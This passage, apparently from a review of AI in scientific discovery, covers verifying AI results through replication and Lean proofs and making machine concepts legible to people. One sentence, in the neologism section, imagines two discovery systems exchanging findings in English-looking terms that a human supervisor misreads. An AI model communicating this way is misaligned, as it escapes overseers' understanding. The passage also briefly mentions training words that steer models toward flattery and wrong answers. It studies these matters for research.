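In a formal correction published in 2026, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand. They concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes and that X-rays alone could not settle the other four. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data. They also said that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper, however, had stated that as far as the team knew, no one had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets before.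 The corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials."

The correction largely concedes the point about novelty but defends most of the syntheses. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, note that the correction counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material from the one predicted.

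Better software can help by reporting its uncertainty. Members of the A-Lab group have since developed Dara, a tool that searches for every plausible mixture of up to five compounds that fits an X-ray pattern. When several mixtures fit, it lists them all and leaves the choice to experts or further measurements (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, *Dara*, 2025). It could still miss a compound that is not among its reference structures. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) warns that a wrong fit can score well on the standard measure and a right one can score badly, so experts rely on inspecting the pattern itself. This is hard to do at scale, and the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson.

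### Physical replication

A reanalysis cannot correct a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument, because it uses the same measurements. Replication produces new measurements, as when physicists in Nanjing built PyTheus's design for entanglement swapping.

Replication can also test a whole method of prediction. Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida chose 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. They counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

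| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure formed | 6 |
| Different ordered structure formed | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure formed | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture formed | 1 |
| Sample separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product not identified | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the top row were fully new; two were already known, and one was a more ordered relative of a known compound. Of the two compounds that formed a different structure, one had no previously reported structure. The researchers had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but they found the earlier reports of several compounds only in a later literature search. Whether a result is new therefore needs a separate check from whether it is true.

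Disorder was again a common problem, but it was partly predictable. A model that uses only chemical composition had estimated the probability of disorder at above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, and at 18–20% for the three fully new compounds.

A failed attempt does not prove that a compound cannot exist, because another method might produce it. Success rates also vary greatly with the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, all from one well-understood chemical family, and another in which none of 15 did.

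Two laboratories that use the same kind of measurement can also make the same mistake. If both had used X-rays on the compound of tin and antimony, both could have reported the ordered version. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore calls for independent measurements of a different kind. This is harder than repeating an experiment, because someone has to know which measurement would tell the two possibilities apart.

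### Formal proof

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes guarantees that the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

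In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture, now a theorem, is about puzzles made of points joined by links. Each point must get one of k colors. Each link has a rule that matches every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. The theorem states that for every small positive number ε, there is a number of colors k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some coloring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no coloring satisfies more than a share ε.

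This has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. The kernel can check an unfamiliar construction the same way as a familiar one, because it only checks whether each step follows.

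People must still check that the formal statement says what they meant, because changing the order of a few words can change a theorem completely. Suppose someone wrote that one number of colors k works for every ε. With 10 colors, choosing colors at random satisfies a tenth of the rules on average, so no puzzle exists in which at most 5% can hold, and telling the two kinds of puzzle apart would be trivial. If someone wrote "for some ε" instead of "for every ε," the statement would be much weaker, and the kernel would still accept a correct proof of it.

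Definitions can also mislead. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are harmless to people who know about them, but they can change what a formula means. A definition that nothing satisfies is worse, because any claim about all the objects that satisfy it is true. For example, it is technically true that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Reviewers can guard against these problems by proving that the defined objects exist and that the definitions give the right results in known special cases. They should also check that nobody has added an extra axiom. These checks usually take far less work than reading the proof.

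An independent proof gives a further check. People who prove a result in their own way also have to state it for themselves, which makes a subtle error in the original statement less likely. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since re-proved it. The method takes about n^2.25 steps for two n-by-n matrices, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes about a trillion multiplications, while n^2.25 is a billion, although the formula leaves out a constant factor that could be very large.

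Individual answers are even easier to check. If someone says that the product of matrices A and B is C, anyone can choose a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, each trial reveals the error at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent trials all miss it is less than one in a million. This works whatever method produced C. But it checks only one product at a time, whereas the theorem covers matrices of every size.

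Empirical science has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Cheaper experiments would narrow this gap but not close it. A theorem is about completely defined objects, whereas a claim about a cell or a crystal depends on measurements that could be faulty and may fail under conditions nobody thought to test. Lean can check that a prediction follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe nature correctly. For instance, OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow establishes that they can produce infinite speeds. It does not show that real water can reach such speeds, because the equations treat water as continuous when it is made of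 molecules.

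## Translating machine concepts into human ones

A finding can pass every available check even though people can't see why it holds or where it will stop holding. To help people understand such findings, researchers have taught them a machine's ideas by example, traced its predictions back to particular inputs, split its internal activity into simpler parts, and trained new words for its concepts. They have also built programs that produce readable results from the start. All of this work needs a standard for deciding when people have understood a result.

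### De Regt's criterion and the teaching test

The philosopher Henk de Regt, at first with Dennis Dieks, defined scientific understanding as the ability to see a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The law for bacteria in a flask, dx/dt = x − x², meets this standard for most biologists. They can see without solving the equation that when the flask is nearly empty, x² is far smaller than x, so the population grows almost exponentially, and that when the flask is nearly full, the two terms almost cancel and growth stops. The formula for the pendulum variable z₀ is just as explicit, but few physicists could tell from it how z₀ changes as the arm rises.

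Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopt de Regt and Dieks's definition of understanding in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* because it refers to what people can do, not to a feeling of insight. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel had earlier dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of research. Lord Kelvin had tied it to mechanical models, and Erwin Schrödinger had tied it to visualization. De Regt and Dieks treat both as tools that can help. Their definition depends on context, so a theory may be intelligible only to specialists.

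A useful discovery need not bring understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine a machine that finds the best energy-storage material yet. By their standard, chemists would not understand the discovery unless they could use the principle behind it in other materials. They also describe a real case that meets this standard. A computer search for high-pressure forms of ammonia, NH₃, found an unexpected stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a common process in acid–base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea to other matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

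Krenn and colleagues also turned the definition into a test, loosely modeled on the Turing test. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both. The teacher passes if the student can explain and apply the theory in new situations about as well as the teacher. The test needs people every time, so Krenn and Champion (2026) concede in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that it cannot be used on a large scale, and they ask whether a computable substitute exists.

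A substitute without a human student would leave out human understanding, though. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that people can know a fact because someone told them, but have to grasp it themselves to understand it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The closest thing to a real test of teaching machine concepts to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack.

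They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero's search considers. For a given position, the search prefers one line and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers after each move and looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one throughout:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

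Here z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the rejected line. The quantity to minimize, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. (Taken literally, a list of zeros would meet the condition, so a working program also has to require some minimum difference.)

As an invented example, suppose the network had only three internal numbers. After two moves of the preferred line they are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), and after two moves of the rejected line they are (0.4, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.2). The weights (1, 0, 0) are enough to distinguish the lines, because the first number is higher on the preferred line both times. The real layers had 16,384 numbers, and the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones to narrow down the possible weights.

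This procedure produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. The researchers kept a candidate only if it passed two filters:

1. **Another network could learn it.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
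2. **Human games seemed to lack it.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the list of weights better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The second filter relies on a modest difference between AlphaZero's games and human games. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games contained 8,269 independent patterns, compared with 7,857 in the same number of positions from human games.

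The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores without saying which player is which:

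| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker than the published standard error would make it.

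The larger weakness is that the study had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider the second explanation possible but less likely for players of this strength. When they taught the weaker network, they also trained it on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions. However, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

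One grandmaster seems to have learned the concept of provoking a small weakness long before exploiting it. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In some continuations, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still come out ahead. The sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The grandmaster did not learn another concept, prioritizing space and active pieces over winning back a lost pawn, and found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

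The grandmasters could apply some of the ideas to new positions, which is much of what the teaching test requires. But nobody could state the ideas precisely. Schut and colleagues call one concept "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and admit that it's not clear what unites the examples of another. They also tried linking the new concepts to known ones, and found, for instance, that the concept behind the queen sacrifice was associated with gaining space. So people may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples before they have any words for it.

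Translating a machine's concepts is easier in chess than it would be in most sciences, because AlphaZero can supply an answer to any puzzle and plays so well that its answer is probably right. A chemist who learned a machine's ideas from examples would often need a new experiment to check an answer.

### A theorem about knots

A simpler method, called attribution, identifies which of a network's inputs a prediction depends on and ignores the network's internal concepts. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used attribution to find a new relationship between two branches of knot theory.

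A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians can describe it by an integer called the signature, σ, calculated from a drawing of how the strands cross. For most knots, they can also measure the geometry of the space around the loop, including its volume. These two descriptions come from different parts of mathematics, but the mathematicians on the team, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, suspected they were connected.

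The team trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It did far better than chance, which suggested a connection between them. The researchers then calculated how much a small change in each input affected the network's error, averaged over many knots. The three numbers that stood out describe two loops on a tube around the knot, one running along the tube (λ, a real number) and one running around it (μ, a complex number, which counts as two). A network given only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

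The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ were 8 and μ were 1 + i, for example, λ/μ would be 4 − 4i and the slope would be 4. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature. The team's first guess was that the gap between them could grow no faster than the knot's volume, and large sets of examples supported it, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke the rule. They proved a corrected version:

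$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

Here vol is the volume, c is a constant, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest point.

The network's part in this was small but useful. It indicated that a relationship existed and which quantities were involved, while people proposed a formula, found that it was wrong, and proved a corrected version. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a 2021 review that conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find the pattern. The theorem does not depend on the network's reliability, and mathematicians can use the slope without knowing that a network was involved.

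Attribution worked here because every input already had a meaning. In a video of a flame, it would only pick out pixels. Schut and colleagues warn that similar methods for highlighting inputs can give incorrect results and encourage people to see what they expect. The mathematicians' proof protected them from these errors, but most sciences have no way to prove their results.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

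When the inputs are not informative enough, researchers can look for concepts inside the network. A single neuron, meaning one of the network's internal numbers, usually responds to several unrelated things, so it rarely matches a single concept. One explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons.

A network with two neurons can record three chemical groups that rarely occur in the same molecule by assigning them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three groups, so it has no clear meaning by itself. But if the two neurons together read (−0.5, 0.87), the reading matches the second direction, so the presence of the second group alone explains it.

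A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find such directions, known as features. It learns a large dictionary of them and describes each reading x of the original network as a sum of only a few:

$$x \approx \sum_i h_i w_i$$

Each wᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and hᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum. It doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so people have to work out afterward what each feature responds to.

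Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that takes molecules as strings of text and represents each one as 768 numbers. They trained the autoencoder on five million molecules. It had 6,144 features and used 80 for each molecule. They compared the best feature with the best neuron as detectors of known chemical groups, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every molecule with the group and flags no others.

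| Chemical group | Share of training molecules | Best feature | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 |
| Cyanamide | 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.030 |

The features had an advantage because there were eight times as many of them as neurons to choose from, but that is hardly enough to explain differences this large. The features also affected what the network produced. When the researchers set the feature for a carbonyl group to zero and converted the result back into a molecule, the carbonyl group was gone and the rest of the structure was largely intact.

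However, the features did not improve prediction. In a test of toxicity, a simple model scored 0.606 with the features and 0.603 with the neurons, a difference well within chance. It relied on 19 features, compared with 213 neurons, so the features would give people much less to interpret.

The most interesting feature responded to three compounds. Two were structurally similar and the third was rather different, but all three act on opioid receptors. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents what drugs do as well as how they are built. It could also be a coincidence, since there were only three compounds and thousands of features to search through.

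Results for other scientific models are similar. Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained an autoencoder on a network that processes electrical recordings of the heart. The best single features detected clinical diagnoses with an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best neurons, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. All the features together predicted slightly better than the neurons (0.946 and 0.929), and the features also picked out many of the same conditions in an independent collection of recordings. *From Observation to Insight* reports that researchers studying networks that process protein sequences have found features for binding sites and recurring structural patterns.

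Duan and colleagues also tested the descriptions of their features. A language model described each feature from the recordings that activated it most, then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would respond to other recordings. This is similar to the teaching test, but it is smaller and automated, and it can run on thousands of features. It shows whether a description is accurate, but not whether a cardiologist would learn anything from it.

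Networks trained on single cells have been less encouraging. They learn from measurements of which genes are active in each cell, and biologists hope they will reveal which genes control which. *From Observation to Insight* describes an analysis of two such networks, Geneformer and scGPT, whose internal connections mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together. Two genes can be active together because a third switches both on, in which case turning one off will not affect the other. The paper also cites a finding that such networks were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. Duan and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders did find biologically meaningful features in the same two networks. A feature can evidently match a real biological category without revealing how the cell works.

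### Explaining the model or explaining the world

In July 2026, *From Observation to Insight* used this record to argue that such methods have a fundamental limit, because they are "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*." Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict the planets' orbits without having learned a law of gravity, and no tool can extract the law from such a network.

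In a standard example from the philosophy of science, people who know the angle of the sun can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but only the pole explains the shadow. A network could predict perfectly in both directions without representing which causes which. The paper therefore proposes training networks from the outset to build their predictions from a small set of reusable mechanisms. It presents this as a blueprint, not a working system.

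The objection holds for extraction alone, but people can also treat an extracted feature as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. If a feature in a cell network suggests that one gene controls another, biologists can switch off the first gene and measure the second. If a feature groups an untested compound with known opioids, chemists can measure whether the compound binds to opioid receptors. Mathematicians did the same with the knot theorem, using a proof instead of an experiment. Because they were proving a statement about knots themselves, the proof did not depend on what the network had learned.

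This reply has a drawback, since every false lead uses up an experiment. Features from a network that has learned only which genes are active together could produce many false leads. It also matters what researchers intervene on. Cohen and colleagues removed a feature and saw the molecule change, which shows that the network uses the feature to represent that group, but not how the group behaves in a test tube.

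### New words for machine concepts

Describing a machine's concept in existing words can also mislead. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron," people will assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend giving such a concept a new name to remind people that it probably differs from their own concept in ways they haven't discovered. A good name would also be short enough to use in sentences, general enough to apply more than once, and specific enough to be informative.

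One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that people can describe anything with the words they already have. One reply is that long descriptions are hard to reuse, just as it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house." Another objection is that better machines will come to share human concepts, but machines with superhuman abilities are arguably more likely to widen the gap.

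In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to create such words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and gave it questions followed by a request such as "Give me a ~ answer," with the new word in place of "~". They then adjusted only the new word's numbers until the model produced the kind of answer they wanted, in one case a single sentence.

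Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the examples. When the researchers asked the model what each word meant, it could often describe the word, although it had seen only example answers and never a definition. For the wrong-answer word, it described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt."

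A model's description of its own word may be made up, so the researchers replaced the word with the description and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the model's first one-word synonym closed only 25%.

The model suggested an odd synonym, "lack," for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it to "give me a *lack* answer," the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the 1.2 sentences in the examples. The word also shortened answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work as synonyms for models but make no sense to people.

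Some of the other odd synonyms may partly reflect the words the researchers started from. They had to start each new word from the numbers that represent an existing word. They started the word for short answers from "accurate," and the model's synonyms for it were "exact," "precise," "accurate" and "identical." They started the word for flattery from "single," and got "unmatched," "unrivaled," "uncommon" and "unique." Even so, several of these synonyms shifted the model's behavior toward the intended concept.

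Machine-only synonyms show that a word can pass a test given only to machines without helping people understand the concept. "Lack" passed the substitution test with two models, but telling a person that the concept meant "lack" would have taught them nothing about it. Similarly, two discovery systems might exchange findings in words that look like English and use each other's terms successfully while a human supervisor misreads them.

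A follow-up gives some support to people who think existing words are enough. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained new words for short answers and for answers suited to children, using another small model, Mistral 7B. They compared the words with plain instructions:

| Share of the gap closed | New word | Plain instruction | Both new words together |
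|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% | 84.5% |
| Answers for children | 69.2% | 85.7% | 23.4% |

The plain instruction worked about as well as the new words for short answers and better for children's answers. The new words also worked badly in combination, although Hewitt and colleagues got better combinations by training several words jointly. When Park and colleagues asked the model to describe its word for children's answers, it sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily." They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word.

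Most of these experiments taught a machine a human concept that a plain instruction could also have conveyed. Translating a machine's concept for people is the opposite task. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to it with a new word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a property for which people have no simple description. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was given five examples instead. This shows that a word can capture such a concept, but not that people came to understand it. None of the three studies tried the method on a scientific finding.

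### Theseus and its readable graphs

Results need less translation when a program produces them in a readable form. Symbolic distillation makes results readable by replacing parts of a network with formulas. Krenn's group made them readable for experiments in quantum optics by changing what the search program works on.

The group had struggled to decipher MELVIN's designs. According to Krenn and Champion, it began to think harder about this problem around 2019, realized that it could not say what understanding meant, and then came across de Regt's book. If understanding is the ability to apply an idea elsewhere without a full calculation, a program should give its answers in a form that people can extend themselves. The result was Theseus, which *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) describes as orders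 of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

Theseus uses the kind of graph that PyTheus later extended, in which lines represent sources of photon pairs. *Virtual Reality for Understanding Artificial-Intelligence-driven Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes a version in which the points represent photon detectors. A line's color shows which value its photons carry. An experiment counts only the cases in which every detector receives exactly one photon, so people can read the result by looking for sets of lines that touch every point exactly once. Theseus removes every unnecessary line, which leaves few such sets to find.

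For example, four points with a line between every two of them have exactly three such sets:

| Lines that fire together | Color | Values at detectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | Red | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | Green | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | Blue | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

As in the entanglement-swapping design, nothing reveals which set fired, so the photons are in all three states at once. The result is a four-photon state related to the three-valued state that MELVIN's designers had wanted.

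To try the same trick with six photons, a physicist can draw six points in a circle and use red for 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, green for 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1, and blue for the diagonals 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. Each color touches every point once, as before. But the lines 1–4, 2–3 and 5–6 also touch every point once, and they have three different colors. This set adds an unwanted case in which the photons do not match, so the design fails unless something cancels that case. Anyone can find this problem with a pencil, without calculating a quantum state, and that is the ability de Regt's definition requires.

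In an example Krenn and Champion give from their own research, Theseus solved a problem about heralded entanglement, in which extra detectors signal, without disturbing the entangled photons, that they exist. The solution was for photons with two possible values, but the physicists saw at once why it worked and extended it to photons with more, which could be useful in future quantum networks.

*Anubuddhi* (2025) points out that a researcher who uses PyTheus still has to build the starting graph, know what its points and lines mean, interpret the result and turn it back into a laboratory setup. The paper instead describes a system of AI agents that designs experiments from a one-line request. All 13 designs it produced were standard experiments, so they don't show that the system can explain an unfamiliar one.

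A program can use a readable form only if one already exists. Physicists already knew how photon sources combine, so they could build that knowledge into Theseus's graphs. Nobody has an equivalent for a flame or a cell. Theseus therefore prevents a translation problem in one well-understood field, but it gives little help with interpreting a variable that a network has already constructed.

### A machine that teaches

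Even Krenn's group cannot translate some of its designs. Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis, they and their collaborators could calculate how the new gravitational-wave detectors would perform but still did not understand the overall idea behind them. The detector study itself gives a more positive account and explains several of the designs in detail.

Krenn and Champion suggest building a "Teacher AI" to help people understand machine concepts. They think people may learn from machines as they learn from one another, through explanation and practice rather than by examining neurons. The teacher would explain its own solutions or those of other systems, answer questions, draw diagrams, find further examples of the same idea and set exercises to check the student's understanding. It would need access to the same simulators that physicists use. Krenn and Champion know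 of no practical effort to build one.

The exercises would matter more than the explanations. A fluent system can give a plausible but false explanation, and a student may not notice. An exercise whose answer people can check independently would expose the mistake. In quantum optics, a student could predict how a changed design will behave and then check the prediction in the simulator. In biology, checking a prediction might take months of laboratory work.

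## Steering what a discovery system looks for

People can influence what a discovery system looks for, which may leave them with less to translate once it has found something. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research on machine-learning theory, calls this a steer, meaning a person's deliberate action to change a run's direction, constraints or scope.

Suppose a team wants a system to study how bacteria grow in a flask. The team can steer it at five points:

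| Point | A choice the team could make | Effect on the system's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and instruments | Supply cell counts instead of photographs | The system starts with a variable that biologists use |
| Permitted building blocks | Allow arithmetic but no learned variables | Every law stays readable |
| Objective | Reward familiar variables as well as accuracy | Unfamiliar variables carry a cost, but the system can still use them |
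| Choice of experiments | Approve each change of temperature or nutrients | The search stays on questions the team cares about |
| Decision to stop or publish | Require a test against rival laws | Fewer untested concepts enter later cycles |

Early choices require little understanding of the system's findings. People can pick an instrument before the search begins, but they have to know what the first nine experiments were about to approve the tenth. Early choices can also do the most damage. If the team never records temperature, no later choice will produce a law that includes it.

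People who supply a discovery system with building blocks may also give it the answer. *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression* (2026) proposes checking for this by running the search three times. The first search gets no hint, the second starts with the suspected piece of the law but can discard it, and the third must keep that piece and can fit only its constants. If all three arrive at the same form, the data alone support it. If only the third succeeds, that is weak evidence for the form, because it shows only that the form can fit the data.

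### An objective that rewards familiarity

Most equation finders already trade accuracy against length. A further term can penalize unfamiliar concepts:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda\cdot\text{complexity} - \mu\cdot\text{distance from known concepts}$$

People set the weights λ and μ. In the example below, λ is 1, complexity is the number of nodes in the formula, and accuracy is the percentage of the variation in new cell counts that a law explains. The population x and its inverse u = 1/x come from the earlier flask example, and z is a number that a network computes from photographs. The accuracies and distances are invented.

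| Law | Accuracy | Nodes | Distance | Score, μ = 0 | Score, μ = 1 | Score, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x − x² | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 90 | **90** |
| du/dt = 1 − u | 95 | 3 | 1 | 92 | **91** | 89 |
| dz/dt = 0.8 − 1.1z | 99 | 5 | 4 | **94** | 90 | 82 |

The learned variable z scores best when μ is below 2/3, u scores best between 2/3 and 2, and the ordinary population x scores best above 2. Replacing u with x doesn't change accuracy, because the two laws make identical predictions, but replacing z with u lowers accuracy by four points. The network may have learned to detect something real, such as a waste product that clouds the liquid, or it may have learned a shortcut. The penalty set by μ is the same in both cases.

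The node counts also make z look simpler than it is, because they leave out the network that defines it. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) argues against hand-set weights in general. It argues that a method should combine fit and complexity into one measure of plausibility, with its assumptions open to inspection.

### Why distance from known concepts is hard to measure

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, built a measure of how familiar a formula is. They collected 161 equations from physics textbooks and Wikipedia and counted how often each operation appears inside another. By this measure, a sum of two sines is more plausible than a sine of a sine, although the two formulas can contain the same parts.

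The researchers tested their measure of familiarity on data from 1,590 supernovae, which show how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Let s be the factor by which the expansion has stretched a supernova's light, and H the expansion rate. An earlier method that favored short descriptions had ranked H² = a·sˢ first, a form that rarely appears in science. When they replaced that method's penalty for complexity with their measure, formulas containing sˢ dropped out of the top four. The standard law, H² = a + b·s³, rose to fourth place, although it was not among the 161 equations.

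The measure also reflected arbitrary features of the collection. It did worse at recovering a plain square root, probably because powers are more common there. It favored dividing by a constant over multiplying by a constant, by odds of about 1.5 to 1 in one case, although the choice makes no difference to the law. Bartlett and colleagues note that another collection could reverse this.

A deeper problem is that the measure depends only on how a formula is arranged, not on what its variables mean. The law for z has the same form as the law for a cooling cup of coffee, so it would count as familiar even though nobody knows what z is.

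A discovery system can also measure how far a candidate law is from accepted theory. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in which the axioms and the candidate law are all polynomials. The program finds the combination of axioms closest to the law and measures the remaining distance between their coefficients. A distance of zero means the law follows from the axioms. The program multiplies this distance by a weight and adds it to the law's error on the data.

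Unlike AI-Descartes, this method uses the theory during the search, not only afterward. It can therefore tolerate some errors in the theory. In one test, two axioms contradicted each other, and real measurements showed which to keep. Cory-Wright and colleagues also found that the program needed fewer data when they gave it more axioms. But the distance depends on the coefficients, which change with the units. And if a variable appears in none of the axioms, as with z, the distance gives no information about what that variable means.

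The set of known concepts also changes. Entropy would once have counted as unfamiliar, and a large μ then would have discouraged a system from finding it.

### When constraints help and when they cost accuracy

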